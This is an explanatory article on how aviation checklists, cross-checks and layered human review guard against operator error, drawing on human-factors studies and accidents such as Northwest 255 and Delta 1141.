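# Checklists and layered human review as safeguards against operator error

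## What checklists and second checks do, and whether they count as automation

A checklist is a written list of actions or conditions that a person confirms one at a time so that none is missed. In a second check, one person checks another person's work. Airlines, hospitals and industrial plants use both to guard against operator error, which is an act or omission by the person running a system that departs from what they intended or what the task required.

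A 2006 review for doctors, *The checklist*, places checklists between an informal reminder, such as a string around the finger, and a protocol, whose mandatory steps lead to a set outcome. Some checklists guide people through a job as they do it, while others are used only afterwards to confirm that the job is complete.

In aviation, second checks are older than the cockpit checklist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) quotes a rule that Benjamin Foulois wrote for the US Army's Signal Corps in 1911. It required the pilot and the mechanic to inspect the aeroplane independently before every flight, and the pilot to report both results to the senior officer. This is an independent check because neither man knows the other's result when he inspects the plane. If the mechanic had first told the pilot that the wires were sound, the pilot's inspection would have been a primed check.

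### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists sort operator errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by pouring orange juice on cereal instead of milk. In a lapse, the person forgets a step, such as taking the original off the photocopier after making copies. In a mistake, the person carries out the wrong plan as intended, for example by driving to the station to catch a train that no longer runs.

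Checklists mainly prevent lapses, because people do not have to remember the steps. They also catch some slips, provided the reader looks at the switch or label instead of relying on memory. They do little to prevent mistakes. A doctor with the wrong diagnosis can complete every item on the treatment list correctly. Catching that error requires another person to consider the diagnosis afresh.

### Why experts forget routine steps

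Between 1987 and 2001, US investigators named crew error as a cause of 27 major airline accidents. *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, by the NASA researcher Dismukes, reports that omitting a normal step played a pivotal role in five of them. One crew never switched on the heater that keeps ice out of the airspeed sensors, and two others took off without setting the flaps. All of these pilots had performed the same steps without trouble on thousands of flights.

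Dismukes explains this through prospective memory, the memory for things one means to do later. A person forms an intention, does other work in the meantime, and must then remember to act without being told. Pilots who forget a step can usually say afterwards exactly what they had meant to do, so the intention was still in memory but didn't come to mind in time. People normally remember an intention when they notice a cue, something they associate with the task.

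In a well-practised routine, each step cues the next. Pilots call this memorised sequence a flow, and it is very reliable as long as the order doesn't change. Dismukes gives the example of setting the flaps, which many crews do just after the checklist that follows engine start. If there is slush on the taxiway, they may wait, to avoid throwing slush onto the flaps. By the time they reach the runway, the usual prompts have passed. The crew must then remember the step without them, and may not realise that it is now easier to forget.

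For evidence on how common this is, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read 1,299 reports that people in airline operations had sent to NASA's confidential incident system in 2001, a random fifth of the year's total. They found 75 memory failures by pilots. Only one was a failure to recall content (a crew remembered another flight's clearance as its own), and the other 74 were forgotten intentions. The researchers sorted those 74 by main cause:

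| Main cause | Reports | What happened in one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cue | 27 | Crew landed without clearance, still tuned to the previous controller |
| Forgot to monitor | 19 | First officer hunted for a switch while the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude |
| Habit took over | 14 | Crew flew its usual route after accepting a change to it |
| Intention poorly formed | 14 | Crew changed runway but left the old runway's heading set |

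The landings without clearance show how crews can forget a step when its usual cue is missing. There were 13, and in all but one the crew had forgotten to change frequency and call the tower. Controllers usually tell a crew to switch at once, so the instruction itself is the cue. In the examples the researchers quote, the controller had told the crew to switch later, at a given point on the approach. By then the pilots were busy, and nothing prompted them to switch.

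These reports are voluntary, and Nowinski and colleagues say they may not represent airline flying as a whole. The ratio of 74 to 1 is probably also partly due to the fact that a pilot who forgets a radio frequency can look it up in the cockpit. The ratio is a better measure of which memory failures get past existing defences than of which ones occur. The table also shows a limit of checklists. A standing list can include "flaps", because every flight needs them, but it can't include a change of route made that day.

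Interruptions do the same damage as a broken sequence. In an experiment, Dodhia and Dismukes had people answer blocks of exam-style questions and sometimes replaced a block with another one midway. Participants were supposed to return to the unfinished block afterwards without an on-screen prompt. Dismukes reports that they did so 48% of the time. A four-second reminder at the start of the interruption raised that to 65%, and so did four seconds of blank screen, which suggests that the pause itself helped. A short message saying that the interruption was over raised it to 90%, and a delay of 8 to 12 seconds before the next block, with a countdown, raised it to 88%. The task was very different from flying an airliner, but the effects are large and point to two simple remedies: pausing briefly when someone interrupts, and putting a conspicuous marker where the work will resume.

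A checklist is a cue of this sort, but somebody has to remember to start it. When Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed after take-off in 1987, investigators blamed the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have shown that the flaps were not set.

### The Model 299

Accounts of the pilot's checklist usually begin with a crash at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. Boeing's Model 299, the four-engined prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off on a test flight for the US Army, climbed steeply to about 300 feet, stalled and fell. Major Ployer Hill, who was flying the model for the first time, and Boeing's test pilot Leslie Tower died of their injuries.

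The board of inquiry attributed the crash to a locked elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, according to findings reproduced in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*. The aircraft had an internal lock to protect its controls on the ground. The board left three possibilities open: nobody had tried to release the lock, the pilot had pressed the handle only part of the way, or the mechanism had failed to disengage. It had no evidence that the mechanism had ever malfunctioned. In a first-person recollection published by the Air Force Historical Foundation, the writer, evidently the co-pilot, Donald Putt, states outright that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls. He adds that the lock on earlier aircraft was a piece of wood with a red streamer. The streamer was an excellent reminder to unlock the controls, and the new internal lock did away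 with it.

Accounts of the aftermath conflict. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that Air Corps personnel wrote checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing, and that Douglas won the bomber competition while Boeing got a consolation order for 13 aircraft. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists when combined with Other Processes*, by Higgins and Boorman of Boeing, says that Boeing's own experts wrote the lists and that Boeing won a re-run of the contest. The magazine's version seems more reliable, since Douglas went on to build about 350 of its bombers.

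A British squadron commander had already written something close to a modern checklist for the Bristol Fighter in 1918. After 1935, crews increasingly had the list in their hands, especially on multi-engined aircraft, though Britain's Royal Air Force still expected its pilots to learn the drill by heart in 1937. The magazine believes that the checklist has saved thousands of lives, which may well be true, but it gives no accident figures.

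### Is a procedure a form of automation?

Cockpit checklists set out in advance what a crew would otherwise have to recall in flight. One can argue that such a procedure is already a form of automation, because someone has made the decisions beforehand and removed the operator's discretion, so the same situation should produce the same output every time.

Procedures resemble automation fairly closely. In *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, Degani and Wiener (1994) say that a procedure exists to specify what the task is, when it is done, who does it, what actions it involves, in what sequence, and what feedback follows. A programmer would want much the same information to automate the task. Degani and Wiener report that airlines trust procedures enough to believe that if a pilot were replaced mid-flight by another with the same qualification, the flight would continue smoothly.

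According to Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, the founders of human factors, the discipline that studies people at work in technical systems, wanted to make people perform as reliably as machines. They also give the formal definition of an automaton as a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of internal states, and two rules. The first rule determines the next state from the current state and input, and the second determines the next output from the same pair. A perfectly followed checklist fits this definition, because when the aircraft is ready to taxi and the reader calls "flaps", only one response is correct, regardless of who gives it.

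*Leto among the Machines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, stretches the idea of automation to offices. It treats a bureaucrat who decides by a fixed, easily read signal as subject to the same failings as a computer that does so. One commenter objected that this was bureaucracy, not automation, and the essay's author conceded that the usage was unusual.

The standard definitions support the commenter. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A textbook chapter, also titled *Automation*, quotes a looser definition that also covers functions a human could conceivably perform, in whole or in part. Under either definition, the work has to pass from the person to something else, but a person using a paper checklist still does the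 work.

Whether checklists count as automation is more than a question of vocabulary, because people, unlike computers, can get bored with a procedure or choose not to follow it. Degani and Wiener once asked a captain about a mandatory taxi procedure and were told, "I just don't do that procedure." Others skipped steps out of boredom or frustration, or joked their way through the standard calls. Degani and Wiener also cite a study of 93 accidents between 1977 and 1984 that destroyed the aircraft. Deviation from basic procedures was the most common crew factor, at 33%, followed by inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member, at 26%. Those figures cover only accidents, so they don't show how often crews deviate harmlessly or how often a cross-check prevents an accident. Degani and Wiener add that the procedure itself may have been a poor one.

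People also do things that no procedure contains. When a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, and with them its normal controls, the captain asked for the procedure and the flight engineer told him there was none. The crew improvised a way to steer, and well over half the passengers survived the crash landing at Sioux City. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described a similar problem in industrial plants, where managers train operators to follow instructions but also count on them to fill the gaps, because written procedures cannot cover every case. If an operator only turns instructions into actions, she remarks, the computer might as well replace the operator with a more reliable device.

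Safety researchers are divided along similar lines. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys review two decades of work on safety rules and find two camps. One sees rules as fixed limits on choice and violations as behavior to suppress. The other sees rules as something expert operators build and adapt locally.

Both sides of the argument over whether procedures count as automation are partly right. A checklist is designed like a program, with the same strengths and the same inability to handle cases its author did not foresee. But a program also needs something to run it. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a scheme for classifying automated work, separates the procedure from its execution when it describes one kind of automation as executing "a predefined procedure". A checklist is executed by a person, whose next action depends on fatigue, habit and interruptions, such as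 someone appearing at the cockpit door. Judging a checklist therefore requires assessing its fidelity, meaning how fully people carry it out as designed, as well as whether its items are the right ones. Ticks are weak evidence of fidelity. As Bainbridge says of operators who keep a log, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Layers, and how strong each one is

Any one person or list will sometimes fail, so organisations use several defences in sequence. When those defences are checks, this is called layered review. In the best-known model of this, the British psychologist James Reason compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that represent its weaknesses, such as a tired checker or an item missing from a list. An error does harm only when the holes in every slice line up and let it through. If two checks each miss one error in ten, and miss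 them independently, together they miss one in a hundred. In practice they tend to miss more, because whatever misled the first checker may also mislead the second, which engineers call dependence.

Safeguards also differ in strength. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks protections in five tiers, starting with removing the hazard, then replacing it with something safer, then engineered controls such as guards. Procedures and checks belong to the fourth tier, administrative controls, which ranks above only protective equipment. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which works on drug errors, has its own ranking. It puts devices that make the wrong action impossible (called interlocks in industry) near the top, and checklists and double checks around the middle, ahead of training and urging people to be careful. Both rankings rest more on reasoning than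 on trials, but the reasoning is good, because a guard rail works whether or not anyone is paying attention. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 6* (2011) quotes a claim that good operating procedures are "the most effective measure" against major accidents caused by operators' failings. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rankings unless it refers to work that people must still do by hand.

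How much a check achieves has to be measured. A before-and-after study compares the same workplace before and after the check was introduced, so any difference may be partly or wholly due to other changes over the same period. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the check at random, which balances those other influences on average. It also matters whether researchers counted errors or harm. Most errors hurt nobody, so a check can prevent many of them without visibly changing the number of deaths or injuries.

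## How a routine cockpit checklist works and how it fails

Airline crews run a separate checklist at each stage of an ordinary flight, such as starting the engines, taxiing, taking off and descending. These lists include the flaps, panels at the back of the wing that extend, together with similar panels at the front called slats, to give more lift at low speed. Crews at Detroit in 1987, Dallas in 1988 and Madrid in 2008 tried to take off without extending them and crashed. More than 300 people died in the three crashes.

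### From the flow to the "complete" call

Once the engines are running, a pilot moves the flap lever to the setting the crew has worked out for that take-off, as part of a memorised sequence of actions. The captain then calls for the checklist by name. The first officer reads the items aloud from a printed card and waits for an answer after "flaps". Before answering, the captain should check the lever, the gauge that shows how far the flaps have moved, and the light that shows whether the slats are out. On one airline's Boeing 727, the correct answer was "fifteen, fifteen, green light", one reading each for the lever, the gauge and the light. The first officer looks too, and reads the next item only if the answer is right. Airlines differ over who reads and who answers, but most use some version of this challenge and response.

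After the last item, the reader announces that the checklist is complete. A paper card looks the same before and after use, so this call is the only reliable sign that the crew has finished and can move on.

Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, point out that this routine contains two kinds of redundancy. The checklist covers items the pilot has already set during the flow, so a pilot has to miss the flaps twice before the error gets through. The two pilots also check each other. This second protection is weaker if the first officer looks only after hearing the answer, because hearing it primes the first officer to see the setting that was called out.

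In the read-do method, two pilots still work together, but they don't go through the items a second time. One pilot reads "flaps", the other moves the lever and announces the new setting, and they go on to the next item. If an interruption makes them skip a line, no later step in the procedure will bring them back to it. Crews use read-do for most emergency lists because nobody needs to have memorised a flow. Many airlines also use it for a few routine jobs, including engine start.

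A crew that treats a flow-then-check list as read-do loses the second check and can also miss steps, because a flow usually contains more steps than the list that follows it. At one airline, the descent flow included switching on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressurisation and scanning the instruments for failure warnings. The checklist repeated only the first two. A pilot who skipped the flow and worked straight from the checklist would complete every item without scanning the instruments.

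### What observers saw from the spare seat

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one US airline on 72 flights, about 140 hours of flying, without telling them that the subject was checklists. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident files. They chose not to count the errors in those files because most reports described what happened to the aircraft but not what went wrong with the checklist. Their study is therefore good evidence of how pilots misuse checklists, but not of how often they do.

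Twenty years later, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) provided counts of how often crews departed from procedure. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008 and noted every departure from the airline's manual that he could see, however small. He and Dismukes call these deviations rather than errors, because some were sensible responses to events and others were hard to avoid. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight: 194 in using checklists, 391 in monitoring (keeping watch on the aircraft and on the other pilot), and 314 in the primary work of operating the aircraft. The checklist deviations fell into six types.

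| Checklist deviation | Times seen | Times caught | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a flow-then-check list as read-do | 48 | 1 | Pilot skipped the descent flow and worked from the card |
| Answered without a proper look | 43 | 7 | Captain answered "on" for an air supply that was off |
| Left out an item, or did it partly or wrongly | 42 | 6 | Pilot said "set" where the manual required a number |
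| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 | Captain called for the taxi list while nearing a runway crossing |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 | Pilot recited the items without reading the card |
| Did not start the list | 13 | 10 | Pilot forgot to call for it |

These numbers are less alarming when compared with the number of chances for error on each flight. One of the airlines used ten checklists per flight, with 197 challenges and responses in total, and a pilot can go wrong at each in several ways. Dismukes and Berman conclude that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%, which is normal for skilled work. But the rate depends on what counts as an opportunity. The average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight comes to about 1.6 for every 100 challenges and responses, and falls below 1% only if each challenge or response counts as several opportunities. Counting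 whole checklists gives a higher rate. If every crew used ten, the 60 flights included 600 checklists, and crews did about one in twelve of them as read-do when they should have done a flow first.

The deviations were also unevenly spread across flights. Berman saw two or fewer in checklist use on 31 flights and between three and thirteen on the other 29. Crews who made more deviations before take-off tended to make more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that part of the difference lay in the crews' habits rather than in the day's weather or traffic. Running late had no detectable effect.

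Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 460 (89%) had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard that turned out not to be needed. Another 44 left the aircraft in a state the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or an incorrectly set system. Some of those settings were on a checklist, so the crew had missed them in both the flow and the check.

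The study has several acknowledged weaknesses. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things. He judged whether pilots were looking at a control by the direction of their heads, and he knew some aircraft better than others. The crews also knew he was there, which probably made them more careful than usual. If so, the true rates are higher.

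### Why pilots answer without looking

Pilots who answer a checklist item without looking are often relying on a real memory of having set the control a minute earlier. But they have also set it on thousands of other flights, perhaps including one that same morning, and they can easily mistake a memory of an earlier flight for one of the current flight. Airline manuals are often vague about whether pilots must look again or may answer from memory.

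Degani and Wiener saw pilots answer as soon as they heard the challenge, particularly in the busy minutes before landing. Some pilots reading the checklist never looked up from the card, so neither pilot was checking anything. A few pilots seemed to know this was unsafe and compensated by giving all the answers first and then checking the controls against them. That works if there is time left and nobody interrupts.

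A pilot can also look straight at a control and misread it. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed had at some time seen a control in the wrong position, perceived it as correct, and given the usual answer. Degani and Wiener explain that long practice builds a mental picture of how the panel looks at that point, which can override what the pilot sees. One flight engineer reported answering that a hydraulic valve was closed when it was open, and could only suggest that seeing it closed on every departure leads one to expect it. Hurrying makes this more likely. Dismukes and Berman note that a person can't take in what an instrument shows in a glance of less than about 0.3 seconds.

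This failure is hard to train away because the pilot has done what the procedure requires and has no sign that anything is wrong. A careless look also almost never has consequences, since the control is nearly always where it should be. Both pairs of researchers recommend that pilots slow their hand movements so that they look more carefully. Degani and Wiener want pilots to touch each control as they check it. Berman saw one first officer point to every switch on the overhead panel while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the actual setting.

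Running the whole list from memory is a more deliberate departure, although it too grows out of practice. On several night flights, Degani and Wiener watched pilots take the card from its slot and "read" it without turning on a light. Others touched the card, left it where it was and recited the items. Dismukes and Berman explain that once people know a sequence by heart, reading it line by line feels slow and laborious, usually just when they are in a hurry. Reciting the list turns it into a second flow that depends on the same memory as the first and is likely to fail in the same place, so the two checks are less independent than they look.

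### Interruptions, and lists that never start

The paper card has no pointer to show how far the crew has got. If someone interrupts, a pilot has to remember the place in the list, and the next radio call can make them forget it. Several airlines required pilots to say "hold" and name the item where they stopped, but most of the pilots interviewed said they rarely did so. Some marked their place with a thumb. Degani and Wiener quote Swain and Guttman's estimates for nuclear plants, which put the chance of error per item at one in a hundred on a list with nowhere to tick items off and three in a thousand on a list with ticks.

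In April 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines DC-9 stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The main wing tanks were empty, but the centre tank held enough fuel to finish the flight. The climb checklist included switching on the centre tank's pumps. During take-off, a knob had come off the autopilot panel and distracted both pilots, and the captain called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer began it, intending to pause partway until the captain asked for the flaps to come in. That request came, followed by a call to change radio frequency, and the pumps were probably still off when the first officer went back to the checklist. The crew switched on every fuel pump during the emergency descent, restarted both engines at about 12,000 feet and landed at Las Vegas.

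In that case the interruption came from inside the cockpit. Crews often stop a checklist because they cannot yet do an item. A pilot estimated that on about three-quarters of departures from one airline's Denver base, the fuel was not yet aboard when the crew finished the preflight list. One crew there put off the fuel item, carried on with the rest, and noticed about ten minutes after take-off that nobody had fuelled the aircraft.

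A crew may also fail to start the list. Pilots rely on informal cues to call for it, such as the doors closing, the clearance to taxi or the line before the runway, and these can pass while the crew is busy or not yet able to begin. One captain reported taxiing on one engine to save fuel, during which company rules forbade completing the taxi list. The list was still undone when the aircraft rolled onto the runway, and an automatic voice warning about the flaps alerted the crew.

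Failing to start a checklist was the rarest of the six deviations that Berman recorded, and by far the easiest to catch. In 10 of the 13 cases, the other pilot suggested running it. A missing checklist is noticeable because both pilots expect to go through it aloud. A careless check is harder to notice because the pilot gives the same spoken response after a glance as after a careful look.

### Who catches the error

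Somebody caught and corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. Berman caught 11 of them, because anyone in the spare seat counts as a crew member and has to speak up about a serious problem. Pilots and others caught 35% of the deviations in primary work, 14% of those in checklist use and 6% of those in monitoring.

The overall figure, which Dismukes and Berman call disquieting, is a poor measure of how well crews protect a flight. Nearly a sixth of all the deviations were late or missing calls of "one thousand feet to go", which the monitoring pilot should make shortly before the aircraft levels off. A chime sounds at the same point, so the pilot flying cannot know that the call is missing until the chime has already alerted the crew. The figure for wrongly set systems is more informative, because these are the errors that checklists exist to catch. Crews or others caught 32 of the 62 and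 missed about half, which is still a lot for a defence that the industry treats as dependable.

Dismukes and Berman cite two earlier studies that found higher rates. Klinect and colleagues reported in 1999 that crews trapped 36% of errors on ordinary airline flights, and Thomas and Petrilli reported 63% in a flight simulator in 2006. Berman recorded even trivial deviations, which nobody bothers to correct, and this probably explains part of the gap.

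The pilot's rank also mattered. Captains caught 27.9% of first officers' deviations when monitoring them, while first officers caught 12.1% of captains' deviations. Captains caught 64 deviations in total and first officers caught 65, but first officers had more opportunities because they were monitoring on 37 of the 60 flights.

Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer errors or noticed them and kept quiet. Simulator research suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. In those experiments, captains tended to correct the other pilot with commands, while first officers hinted, and first officers were less likely to speak when the captain would lose face. Pilots of both ranks most often said they had kept quiet because the error seemed too minor to mention. Their silence is understandable between colleagues who share a cockpit for several days, but a missed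 check that seems minor can leave a control set incorrectly.

Degani and Wiener saw an extreme case of such silence on the Boeing 757, where two of the six crews they watched flew a whole leg without using the checklists and the first officer said nothing. Both times, the captain was the monitoring pilot, and the leg was short and the last of the day. Friendly crews can have the opposite problem, because each pilot believes the other is competent and relaxes. To counter the effect of rank, some captains use the first briefing of the trip to tell the first officer that they expect to make errors and want to hear about them. Dismukes and Berman recommend this, though they had no data on whether it works.

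### Northwest 255 and three later accidents

Northwest Airlines flight 255 left its gate in Detroit at about 8:32 p.m. on 16 August 1987, bound for Phoenix with 155 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed the next 13 minutes from the flight recorders.

The crew completed the engine-start checklist while a tug pushed the aircraft back. A few minutes earlier, the control tower had changed the direction of take-offs, so the pilots had prepared figures for the wrong runway. At 8:35 a controller gave them a route to the new one and told them to change radio frequency. The first officer repeated the route but not the frequency, did not retune the radio, and then left that channel to listen to the latest recorded airport information. At 8:37 the captain asked whether the aircraft was light enough for the new runway, the shortest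 of the three available, and the first officer checked a manual. Meanwhile the captain missed a turn, and the first officer had to call the controller for another route.

Together, these ordinary tasks filled the time in which the crew would normally have run the taxi checklist. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished that list within a minute or two of starting to move. By the time flight 255's crew had dealt with the interruptions, the aircraft had passed the part of the airport where they would normally have thought of the list. Northwest's rules required the captain to call for each checklist by name and the first officer to prompt a captain who forgot. After engine start, the captain called for no checklists, and the first officer did not prompt the captain to. Instead, the first officer began reading items unasked and did some of the captain's, so nobody was left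 to check the first officer's work.

At 8:42 the controller told the crew to line up on the runway and wait. They waited about two minutes, and no procedure required them to go back to the flaps during that time. Until the previous December, flaps had been an item on both the taxi list and the before-take-off list. The airline had duplicated the item only temporarily, while moving it from one list to the other, and then removed it from the before-take-off list. If it had still been there, the crew would have had one more chance to notice the lever, although given how they performed that evening, they might well have missed it again.

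The take-off run began at 8:44. An automatic warning should have sounded, but it had no electrical power, for reasons the investigators never established. The aircraft left the ground late, rolled from side to side on the edge of a stall, and hit a light pole beyond the runway about 14 seconds later. The crash killed 154 people aboard and two on the ground. A four-year-old girl was the only survivor from the aircraft.

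The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) concludes from the flight data that the flap lever stayed in the retracted position. Two Northwest first officers who watched the take-off from other aircraft nevertheless recalled seeing the flaps extended, and one added that this was normal. The light was fading, but they may also have seen what they expected to see.

Colleagues described the captain as a strict, by-the-book pilot who always used the checklist, and the two men had flown 18 legs together that month, so carelessness is not a convincing explanation of this accident. The NTSB calculated that with the flaps and slats set, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by about 600 feet, which means that one look at the lever would almost certainly have prevented the crash.

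Just over a year later, on 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth with its flaps up. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that 14 of the 108 people aboard died. This crew had run the checklist. The voice recorder captured the challenge "flaps" and the answer "fifteen, fifteen, green light", which was the correct wording but did not match the actual flap setting. According to Degani and Wiener, the NTSB measured less than a second between challenge and response, which is hardly enough time to look at one instrument, let alone three.

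The crew was also in a hurry. They had started their third engine late, believing that three aircraft were ahead of them, and within 15 seconds the tower told them to taxi onto the runway. The flaps item came after the delayed engine start on the checklist. The crew had had time to spare earlier, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the pilots chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes shortly before take-off, in breach of federal rules.

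Spanair flight 5022 crashed at Madrid in 2008, killing 154 people, after the same two failures as in the first two accidents. The crew tried to take off without flaps, and the warning did not sound. The aircraft was an MD-82, another name for the DC-9-82 that crashed at Detroit 21 years earlier. Attention to checklists in the intervening years had not prevented the two failures from occurring together again.

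In the fourth accident, in 2014, a Gulfstream business jet with a private crew ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had left on the lock that holds the controls still when the aircraft is parked, as the crew of the Model 299 probably did in 1935, and had not made the routine check that the controls moved freely. The NTSB found from recorded data that they had omitted a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. Unlike the crews at Detroit and Dallas, who failed at a procedure they normally used, the Bedford pilots had stopped making the check routinely long before the accident.

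### How to design the list

Degani and Wiener drew up 16 design rules from their observations and from the accidents at Detroit and Dallas. The rules concern the order and timing of the list as much as its wording.

Checklist length was the most disputed question. On the Boeing 757, one airline's lists for the period between engine start and take-off had 50 items and another's had 13. Managers and lawyers tend to add items because they don't want to have to explain after an accident why one was missing. Some airlines also used the list to address unrelated problems. After two flights landed with cabin crew still standing, a US government inspector had one carrier add the "no smoking" sign to its landing list, although the sign already came on automatically. The argument against long lists is that each item becomes easier to overlook, and that a pilot who flies up to ten short legs a day will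 start taking shortcuts. Degani and Wiener therefore recommend splitting long lists into small groups of related items. They acknowledge that short lists also have a drawback, since the 757 crews who ignored their checklists had a very short one that was easy to memorize.

The items should follow the layout of the cockpit, from the top of a panel to the bottom and in the same direction as the flow. If someone interrupts, the position of the pilot's hand then helps show where the crew stopped. The order should also match events outside. If the checklist calls for checking the cargo doors while loaders still need them open, the crew will have to postpone the item and may forget it.

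The most important items should still come as near the start of the list as possible, usually even when this conflicts with the layout. Captains tend to call for a list at a quiet moment, so the first item is most likely to get proper attention. The risk of interruption grows with each item after that, and the Delta crew reached "flaps" at a particularly bad time.

Degani and Wiener want crews to finish the taxi checklist close to the gate and far from any runway. This leaves time to discover a mistake and lets both pilots look outside where other aircraft are moving. One captain reported that while both pilots were busy with the checklist, their aircraft nearly rolled onto an active runway and stopped just short of it as another aircraft passed in front on its take-off run.

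Two more rules apply directly to the accidents. Pilots should answer with the actual value, because "set" is too easy to say without looking. The Delta crew showed that pilots can also recite a value without checking it, so this rule makes empty answers harder but doesn't prevent them. One or two vital settings that may change with the runway, such as flaps, should appear on two lists, an arrangement Northwest had just abandoned. Degani and Wiener thought it would be a mistake to repeat many items, because crews would take the whole list less seriously.

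These rules are sensible, but almost none of them rested on experiments. Wiener had told the Northwest inquiry that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist. Dismukes and Berman thought in 2010 that checklists had improved a good deal, but they also said that few studies had tested the assumptions behind them. They also found a trade-off that the rules do not resolve. Some pilots who answered a single item called "hydraulics" checked the switches and forgot the gauges. Splitting the item in two would help but make the list longer.

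### Why nobody has tested flying without checklists

U.S. airlines could not legally run the most direct test of checklists, which would be to assign some flights to use them and others to do without. Federal rules require an airline to provide an approved procedure covering every item the crew must check for safety before starting the engines, taking off or landing. Crews must follow the procedure, and it must not rely on their memory.

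Even if the law allowed such a trial, it would be impractical because crashes are so rare. Suppose that one flight in a million crashed without checklists and one in two million with them. Researchers would need nearly 90 million flights, with about 65 crashes among them, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

Aviation has to rely on indirect evidence instead. An accident inquiry can sometimes establish that one omitted check would have prevented a crash, and the NTSB's calculations for flight 255 come very close to doing so. But inquiries cover only failures. An NTSB study, for example, found poor monitoring or challenging in 84% of the major US airline accidents blamed on crews over a 12-year period. Observers such as Berman study ordinary flights, where they can measure how closely crews follow checklists and count the errors crews catch.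 But every crew they watch has a checklist, so they can't compare crews with and without one. Together these sources provide strong evidence that checklists prevent some crashes, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

Researchers can avoid the legal and statistical obstacles by using a simulator, where they can count errors instead of crashes. In 1982, Rouse and colleagues used one to compare paper checklists with a computerised version. They found that people made fewer errors with the computer but worked faster with paper. The same method could compare using a checklist with using none. However, the results might not carry over to real flights. Crews in Thomas and Petrilli's simulator caught 63% of their errors, more than three times the share Berman recorded on working flights, and differences in what the researchers counted may not explain all of that gap.

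## Checklists for emergencies

An emergency checklist gives the steps for handling one failure, such as an engine fire on an aircraft or a cardiac arrest during surgery. Airlines bind these lists into a quick reference handbook that stays in the cockpit, and some hospitals keep a set of cards in a drawer of each anaesthetic machine.

Emergency checklists are usually read-do, meaning that operators perform each step as they read it, so these checklists lack the backup that a routine one has when operators have already done the steps from memory. Many also branch. If both of an aircraft's engines fail, for example, the right steps depend on whether any fuel is left. People seldom need any one of these lists. *Emergency Airway Management*, a 2025 review, reports that anaesthetists and intensive care doctors encounter, on average 2.6 times in a career, a patient whom they can neither intubate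 nor supply with oxygen by other means.

Stress reduces how much people can hold in mind and makes it harder to do sums or switch between tasks, according to *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* by the NASA researcher Burian (2006). It also fixes their attention on the most threatening cue, such as a fast-falling fuel gauge.

### Where emergency lists fail

Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* compares what checklist designers expect with what crews encounter. It draws on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had experienced emergencies or other abnormal events, and on simulator sessions with a similar number of pilots. It also covers accident and incident reports, and checklists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines. It describes many ways a checklist can fail but doesn't measure how common each is.

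The crew first has to choose the right list. In simulator training, crews often responded to a low-oil-pressure alert with the list for low oil pressure, although the pressure had dropped because the engine had stopped. A paper list can help a crew confirm the choice with its title, a description of the condition or a picture of the warning light. In this example the picture would have matched, so only an instruction to check other instruments would have exposed the error. Burian found that lists rarely include such an instruction.

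Sometimes no suitable checklist exists. In March 2000, the captain's and first officer's instruments began to disagree just after their Boeing 737 took off, and the captain found nothing in the handbook that applied. The cause was a damaged sensor on the outside of the aircraft. The weather was good and the crew returned safely.

Even if a list exists, the crew still has to find it. In 1980, the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 spent several minutes looking for the cargo fire list in the "Abnormal" section of the handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died, though the list might not have saved them. Burian recommends indexing each list under every name a pilot might try and printing the urgent ones in two places. Some newer aircraft display the list automatically with the alert.

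Once the crew has the list, it may refer them to another list or to a table of figures, and they can lose their place each time they switch. They may also have to do arithmetic. One handbook required pilots to multiply the normal landing distance by a factor between 1.1 and 1.725, depending on what had failed, and several crews in the simulator struggled with this. Some instructors told them to double the distance instead, which is cautious but could rule out a runway that was long enough.

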